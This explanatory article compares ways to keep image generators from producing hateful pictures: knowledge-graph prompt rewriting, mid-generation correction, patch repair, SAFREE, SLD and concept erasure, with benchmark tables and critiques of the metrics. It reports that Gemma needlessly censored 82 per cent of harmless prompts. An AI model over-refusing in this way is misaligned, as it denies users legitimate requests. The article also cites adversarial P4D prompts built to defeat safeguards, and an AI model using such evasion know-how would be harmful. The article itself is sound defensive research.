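The graph has about 10,000 text entries and 1,000 visual prototypes. The text entries include hateful concepts and the slurs and stock phrases that express them. Each visual prototype is a CLIP embedding that represents a concept's typical look. Named relations link each slur to its concept and each concept to a neutral counterpart, so a program can replace hateful material instead of just deleting it.

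Suppose a user requests a picture of a member of a religious minority at an airport, but uses a slur for the group. A program looks up the prompt's words in the graph, allowing for disguised spellings, while a text classifier labels the stance of each clause. The program then replaces the slur with the group's ordinary name. It keeps the reference to the minority because removing every mention of a group would itself be harmful.

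The generator may still draw the traveller with a weapon if its training data linked the minority with terrorism. When about 90 per cent of the steps are complete, the program decodes a preview and compares it with the hateful prototypes. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program adds noise to return to about the 30 per cent mark, blends the unfinished picture with a neutral one, and continues with a neutral prompt. In a run of 50 steps, it goes back from step 45 to step 15, so the generator performs 80 steps in total. This correction goes beyond surface-level control because it edits the intermediate state.

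Finally, the program divides the finished picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and compares each patch with the hateful prototypes and prototypes of safe scenes. If a patch scored 0.27 for the closest hateful prototype and 0.22 for the closest safe one, the program would repaint that patch using a neutral prompt. The user gets a repaired picture instead of the black one that Stable Diffusion's own filter would return. But checking patches separately could miss a stereotype that depends on a person in one patch and an object in another.

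### SAFREE and SLD

Prasad and colleagues compared their system with two existing methods that also leave the generator's weights unchanged. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start from a list of forbidden phrases and look for the words that pull a prompt towards them. Their program leaves out one token at a time and measures how far the average embedding of the remaining tokens lies from the space spanned by the forbidden phrases. It flags token i if

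dᵢ > 1.01 × (average of the other distances)

If each token of a three-token prompt is left out in turn, the remaining tokens might be at distances of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.60 from the forbidden phrases. The program flags only the third token, because leaving it out moves the prompt much further from those phrases. It then removes the part of that token's embedding that points towards them. If the forbidden direction were the first of two coordinates, an embedding of (0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8). SAFREE also adjusts features inside the network during generation, so it is only partly a surface method.

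*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD, 2022) works during generation. It extends classifier-free guidance so that each step also moves the image away from a written description of unwanted content.

### Results on 25,000 prompts

The prompts came from a benchmark in *DETONATE* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025), built from hateful posts about race, gender and disability. Each setup produced four pictures per prompt, and a separate classifier labelled each one hateful or not. The table gives the share labelled hateful and two quality scores for the generators SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last three rows are cumulative.

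| Setup | SDXL: hateful | SDXL: CLIP score | SDXL: AQI | SD 1.5: hateful | SD 1.5: CLIP score | SD 1.5: AQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.31 | 0.310 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.330 | 0.22 |
| SAFREE | 0.22 | 0.305 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.320 | 0.27 |
| SLD | 0.18 | 0.320 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.335 | 0.30 |
| Prompt rewriting | 0.17 | 0.330 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.345 | 0.31 |
| + correction during generation | 0.11 | 0.340 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.36 |
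| + repair of the finished picture | 0.09 | 0.335 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.350 | 0.35 |

Prompt rewriting gave most of the improvement. It accounted for 0.14 of the total drop of 0.22 (64 per cent) with SDXL, and for 60 per cent of the drop with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also did slightly better than SLD, which intervenes at every step, but Prasad and colleagues do not specify which of SLD's several strength settings they used.

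The quality scores are harder to interpret. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text, but the paper does not specify whether that text is the original prompt or the rewritten one. If it is the original, the rise in the score is surprising, because a picture without the hateful content should match that prompt less well. The paper describes AQI as aesthetic quality, but in *DETONATE*, from the same research group, AQI stands for "Alignment Quality Index" and measures how clearly a model's internal states separate safe pictures from unsafe ones. The AQI column may therefore not measure how the pictures look.

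The benchmark probably also favours prompt rewriting. Its prompts are whole hateful posts, which few people who want a picture would type. Prasad, Borah and colleagues found the posts by searching for keywords, many of them slurs, so a program that looks up slurs should do well on these prompts.

### The missing combination

The three steps can be switched on or off in eight combinations, and Prasad and colleagues report four. They did not test rewriting the prompt and repairing the finished picture with no correction during generation. That combination would show how much surface-level control can do when applied to both the prompt and the picture.

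The published figures allow only a rough guess at how the system would perform without the middle step. Repair removed 18 per cent of the hateful SDXL pictures left after the other two steps, lowering the figure from 0.11 to 0.09. If it removed the same share directly after prompt rewriting, the figure would fall from 0.17 to 0.14. But repair would then also receive the pictures that the middle step normally corrects. Because both steps compare pictures with the same prototypes, repair might catch many of these too, and the result could be close to the full system's 0.09.

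Prasad and colleagues conclude that each step corrects a different class of error, but they did not sort the errors by cause, so the totals cannot establish this. A picture corrected at the middle step might have been just as easy to correct at the last one.

### A second test by the same group

In *TIDIER*, Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested a related system in November. It rewrites prompts and corrects pictures during generation, but does not repair finished ones. The test used 1,000 prompts: 400 that were openly hateful, 400 that expressed a stereotype without a slur, and 200 that were harmless. The table gives the share of pictures flagged as hateful. RECE and TRCE are concept-erasure methods, which change a generator's weights so it no longer depicts a chosen concept.

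| Method | SDXL | SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SAFREE | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| SLD | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| RECE | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| TRCE | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Correction during generation only | 0.27 | – |
| Prompt rewriting only | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Prompt rewriting and correction | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The November paper is not an independent replication of the June one, and its figures call for some caution. Both papers report hateful shares and CLIP scores for the same five setups on both generators. Sixteen of these 20 figures are identical, including all ten for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The other four are the SDXL hateful shares for the four controls, where the gains are much smaller in November than in June. The papers describe different sets of prompts, and the November graph has only 825 entries and 228 visual prototypes. Separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so closely, so some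 of the results may come from the same runs.

In the November paper's SDXL runs, prompt rewriting lowered the flagged share more than correction during generation did, whichever came first. Rewriting lowered it by 0.07 when it came first and by 0.06 when added to correction. Correction lowered it by 0.04 alone and by 0.03 when added to rewriting. The run with correction alone helps to answer an objection to the June result, that prompt rewriting might owe its large share of the reduction to coming first, when there are the most hateful pictures to remove.

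The result also holds with other classifiers. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues used three more to score the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures. Across all four classifiers, prompt rewriting accounted for 52 to 77 per cent of the total reduction.

The measured benefit of the middle step depends heavily on which score is used. When the researchers added correction to prompt rewriting, the system's own harm score on hateful prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.24, but the separate classifier's score over all prompts fell only from 0.24 to 0.21. The system uses its own score to decide when to correct a picture and keeps correcting until that score improves, so it will naturally do well on that score.

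### Why some pictures stayed hateful

In June, 17 per cent of the SDXL pictures were still hateful after prompt rewriting. Prasad and colleagues think the generator produced hateful motifs from clean prompts, but they report no check that the prompts were clean. The program might have missed a new slur or a stereotype expressed in ordinary words.

The November figures give each explanation some support. The program detected 95 per cent of the openly hateful prompts, but the classifier still flagged 29 per cent of the SDXL pictures from this group after rewriting. Undetected prompts can account for at most 5 of those 29 percentage points, so the rest must have come from prompts that the program detected. Either the generator added the hateful content, or the rewriting left some of it in, or the classifier was wrong. The published averages imply that the classifier also flagged about 5 per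 cent of the pictures from harmless prompts, so false alarms may account for some of the remainder.

Missed prompts matter more when a stereotype is expressed indirectly, with no slur to look up. The program detected 84 per cent of such prompts, and 28.5 per cent of the pictures generated from the whole set were flagged. The 16 per cent it missed could explain up to 16 of those 28.5 percentage points, more than half.

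Gaps in the graph have a large effect too. When Kaippilly Mana and colleagues removed half of its terms and stereotype patterns, the flagged share with Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.21, even though correction during generation was still switched on. Because the steps share one graph, a concept missing from it can get past all of them.

### Does it need to be a graph?

Prasad and colleagues credit the shared graph with keeping the three steps from working against one another. They did not test a version with a separate knowledge source for each step, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from sharing the graph rather than from having three steps.

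Kaippilly Mana and colleagues tested whether a graph works better than a flat list of the same terms and prototypes. In prompt rewriting with SDXL, the list lowered the flagged share from 0.31 to 0.28, and the graph lowered it to 0.24. The two detected openly hateful prompts equally well, with an F1 of 0.91. On indirect stereotypes, the list's F1 was 0.61 and the graph's was 0.81. Randomly rewiring the graph's links reduced its score to 0.50, so the gain came from the content of the links rather than from having more data.

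The links help because a stereotype can combine words that are harmless on their own. A prompt might place a member of a religious minority next to explosives at an airport, but neither the name of the group nor "airport" is hateful. The graph stores the whole combination as a pattern, along with a neutral scene, such as the same person walking through the airport. By the program's own check, replacing only the words for the person left 76 per cent of such stereotypes intact, while replacing the whole phrase left 8 per cent.

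A language model can rewrite prompts without a graph. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, reduced the toxicity of the prompts themselves from 0.69 to 0.12, while the graph reduced it to 0.21. But Gemma needlessly censored 82 per cent of the harmless prompts, often by deleting the mention of a group, compared with 12 per cent for the graph. A larger model with better instructions might be far more selective, so this comparison does not show that a graph is necessary.

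Even a 12 per cent error rate is high for a public service, where most prompts are harmless. But the harmless prompts in this test all mentioned sensitive identities, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. The June experiment used only hateful posts, so it could not measure this kind of error.

The graph makes the rewriting easy to inspect because, for each change, the program records the matched term or pattern, the concept it belongs to and the replacement. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues recommend telling users when the system has intervened. They also warn that a published list of slurs and stereotypes could help people write prompts that evade it.

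### Surface control against concept erasure

Prasad and colleagues did not test retraining, though they expect it to correct errors that controls at the time of use cannot. The closest comparison on the same benchmark comes from Prasad, Borah and colleagues, who trained SDXL to prefer the harmless picture in each of about 100,000 pairs. A standard training method lowered the flagged share from 0.31 to 0.19, and the best version of their own method lowered it to 0.12. The best retrained model did better than prompt rewriting alone in the June experiment (0.17) but worse than all three steps together (0.09).

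This is only a rough comparison between two papers. The training pairs were also made from the benchmark's roughly 25,000 prompts, yet the paper describes the test set as 25,000 held-out prompts from the same benchmark. It does not explain how the two sets could be separate, and a model tested on prompts it was trained on would have an unfair advantage.

Concept erasure is a more targeted way to change the weights. According to *TEA* (2026), methods that retrain the model remove a concept permanently, but they often need a lot of computation and can make unrelated pictures worse. Other methods calculate the change to the weights directly, which is quick but leaves the model vulnerable to prompts designed to bring the concept back.

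In the November test, prompt rewriting did about as well as erasure. It was slightly better than RECE and TRCE with SDXL and slightly worse with Stable Diffusion 1.5. If each prompt produced one picture, rewriting and TRCE differed by ten pictures in 1,000 with SDXL. No run combined erasure with prompt rewriting, so the test does not show whether the two would correct different errors.

Another research group found a similar result for an output filter. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) compared several defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including the official filter and ESD, an erasure method that retrains the model. The table shows the percentage of unsafe pictures.

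| Defence | Hate | Sexual content | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Official output filter | 18 | 8 | 21 |
| ESD | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| SLD | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The filter and ESD performed almost equally overall, although the filter only blocks finished pictures and ESD changes the model's weights. SLD did much better than both on hate. That result is hard to reconcile with the November test, where SLD did not improve SDXL's results. The conflict suggests that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the prompts and the generator.

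Erasure methods also differ greatly. Yoon and colleagues tested several on prompts that lead to nudity, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts in one set, P4D, were built to defeat safeguards. They succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time with no defence, 75.0 per cent with ESD, 38.1 per cent with RECE and 14.6 per cent with MACE, another erasure method. SAFREE, which changes no weights, allowed 38.4 per cent. MACE was the most secure of these but did the most damage to ordinary pictures. It scored 0.711 on a test of how faithfully pictures follow harmless prompts, compared with 0.790 for SAFREE and 0.803 for the unprotected model.

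As with retrieval and retraining for text, the faster choice overall depends on volume. ESD needed about 4,500 seconds of training and then 6.78 seconds per picture, whereas SAFREE needed no training but 9.85 seconds per picture. ESD's total time drops below SAFREE's after about 1,500 pictures. RECE takes about three seconds to edit the weights, so its total time matches SAFREE's after a single picture.

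Prompt rewriting avoids most of this trade-off. In the tests by Kaippilly Mana and colleagues, it added 0.01 seconds, less than the normal variation between runs, to a generation time of 16.06 seconds. Checking a preview raised the time to 16.41 seconds, and correcting the picture raised it to 28.02 seconds. These figures exclude the work of building the graph. The researchers wrote some of the stereotype patterns by hand, extracted others from collections of hate speech and had six people check the result. Someone also has to keep adding new slurs and stereotypes to the graph, and the system's tool for finding them only makes suggestions for people to review.
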